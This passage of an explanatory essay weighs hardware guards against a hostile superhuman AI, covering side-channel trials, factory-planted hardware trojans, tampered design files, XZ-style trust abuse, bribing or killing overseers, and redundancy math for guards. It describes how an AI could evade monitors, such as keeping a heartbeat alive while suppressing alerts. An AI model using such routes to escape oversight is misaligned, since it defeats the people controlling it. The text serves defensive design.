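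A defender can also make trials risky for the AI. Suppose sensors detect one strange trial in 10,000 and then shut the server down. The AI's chance of running 250,000 trials undetected is 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 72 billion. A capable AI would need fewer trials than a blind evolutionary search, because it could reason about the physics. With 5,000 trials, its chance of going undetected would be 61 percent.

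The attacker might also practise elsewhere, on a purchased copy of the same chip. This would help with effects that work on many copies, such as the memory disturbance behind Rowhammer, but not much with an effect as delicate as Thompson's, which depended on one part of one chip. In 2015, Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University developed a program that sent data from a computer with no special hardware to a modified phone nearby, using only radio waves from the wires between the computer's processor and memory. Changing a separate chip's memory by radio would be far harder than sending data out this way. Metal shielding, a filtered power supply and a few centimetres of distance would make both harder.

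### Tampering before the guard exists

An attacker who can't get past a finished guard might change it at the factory. In 2016, Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a hidden circuit, about the size of a logic gate, that stores electric charge. The circuit gains a little charge each time a particular wire switches, but the charge leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch the wire often enough to fill the circuit. When a malicious program switched the wire rapidly, the circuit filled and changed one bit in the processor, which gave the program full privileges. A similar circuit in the payment server's memory controller could clear the lock bit on its address filter.

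Microscopes can find many such changes. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this in 2023 by comparing electron-microscope images of four chips with their design files. One group had made 40 small differences between the designs and the chips, and a second group found 37 of them. The three it missed were all in the most modern chip, whose smallest features measured about 28 nanometres, compared with 40, 65 and 90 nanometres in the others. The second group also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip.

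Leading AI chips have much smaller features than any of these, so imaging them thoroughly would be harder. But a guard doesn't need such small features. A flash filter or a payment limiter would fit easily on an old 90 nanometre chip, where the researchers found every change.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the chip in the server can't be the one that was examined. If the factory altered the mask, the stencil that prints every chip in a batch, examining one chip could be enough. If a thief swapped one chip in 1,000 during delivery, an inspector would have to destroy 693 for an even chance of including a swapped one. Infrared light can pass through the back of some working chips without damaging them, but it shows blocks of circuitry, not individual transistors.

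Some changes also do not alter the visible shapes on a chip. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues described how a factory could change the chemical treatment of a few transistors so that they always gave the same output. In the design of an Intel random number generator, this would cut the unpredictability of a 128-bit number to 32 bits. An attacker could then easily try all of the roughly four billion possibilities, yet the numbers would still pass standard tests for randomness. Other researchers later showed how to detect such changes with an electron microscope, though this requires extra preparation and measurement.

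A comparison with the design files can't detect a change to the files themselves. A capable AI is quite likely to have access to them, because engineers increasingly use AI to write code and check designs. The company could have people and a different AI model review each change, and could produce the chip's layout with two sets of tools to see if the results agree. This is practical for a few thousand lines of Verilog, but much less so for an entire server processor.

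The remaining route for an AI is to exploit people's trust. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain XZ Utils, a compression tool in most versions of Linux, and then hid a backdoor in it. An engineer at Microsoft found the backdoor in March 2024 while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Such patience would be easy for an AI, which could build trust with hundreds of maintainers at once.

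*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* raises the possibility that an AI would bribe or kill the people with authority to shut it down. The paper's dead-man switch would help against murder, but a bribed official could keep sending the "All-OK" signal. Requiring signatures from several organisations would protect better against bribery.

### How much extra guards help

Any guard might have a hidden flaw, so a designer might install several. As with Wittkotter's security units, how much this helps depends on whether the guards fail independently. If three guards each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.001 if their failures are independent, but about 0.1 if they share every flaw. Real guards probably fall in between, because some of their failures have a common cause, such as a stolen key or a mistake in a shared design.

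Safety engineers have a simple model for this. Let *p* be the chance that one guard fails, and let β be the share of failures that affect every guard at once. The chance that all *n* guards fail is approximately

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.1, β = 0.1 and *n* = 3, this gives 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 0.011. A complete failure is nearly 11 times as likely when a tenth of the failures are shared as when all failures are independent.

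| Guards | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **2** | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| **3** | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| **5** | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

In the last column, the fourth and fifth guards hardly help, because no number of guards can bring the total below β*p* = 0.01. Reducing the shared failures from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the total far more than adding guards would.

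Teams who work separately still make related mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs ran on a million test cases, and in 1,255 of them at least two programs failed together, far more often than if their failures had been independent. Several programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

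The problem may be worse if AI writes or checks the guards, because three guards from three companies could share a blind spot if the same model worked on all of them. An intelligent attacker would also look for common weaknesses, so a figure for β based on accidents is probably too low. Using guards that work in different ways would help. A proved circuit on the flash wires, a limit in the payment chip and a call from the bank to confirm large payments have little in common, although a deceived manager might still defeat the last two.

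### Could a minimal guard withstand a superhuman attacker?

Optimists argue that some security functions are simple enough to check against every input an attacker could send. Apart from the part that compares addresses, the payment server's flash filter has four states, and each byte it receives has one of 256 values, so a person could check all 1,024 entries in its transition table. A more intelligent attacker would face the same table, just as a superhuman player can't beat someone who plays noughts and crosses correctly. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* grants that a superintelligence would be better than people at exploiting complicated systems, but suggests that simple "circuit-breakers" outside its reach could offset that advantage, since it would still have to obey the laws of nature.

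Sceptics reply that an attacker doesn't have to limit itself to the signals described in the table. The filter is a physical chip, and an attacker could exploit the hardware itself or interfere with how it is made, delivered or connected. The proof also rests on assumptions written by people, who could include only the dangers they had thought of. An evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce an oscillator produced a radio instead, and a superhuman designer might find something equally surprising on purpose.

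The optimists have the better case for a narrow claim, such as "no message in the mailbox can raise the payment limit". Engineers can prove that for every message, so an attacker would have to break one of the proof's physical assumptions, with few trials and little feedback. The sceptics are more convincing when they doubt the broader claim that an AI on the server can't rob the company, because that also depends on invoices, managers, suppliers and the chip factory, and nobody knows how to write a specification for all of them.

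Detecting a hostile AI from its network traffic would be the hardest job for a minimal guard. A crude detector would either shut down harmless machines or miss hostile ones. To stay accurate without updates, a detector would have to be designed to catch attackers that didn't yet exist. If developers kept updating it, the attacker could target them or the update channel.

Engineers could reduce the danger by splitting the detector in two. Complicated software would read the traffic, and a small fixed circuit would send the software's alerts to a supervisor in a rigid format, along with a regular signal that the software was still running. An attacker who took over the software could send false alerts but no other kind of message. If the software crashed, the signal would stop and the supervisor would notice. But the attacker could also keep the signal going and report nothing suspicious, and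 the supervisor couldn't tell this apart from a real absence of suspicious traffic.
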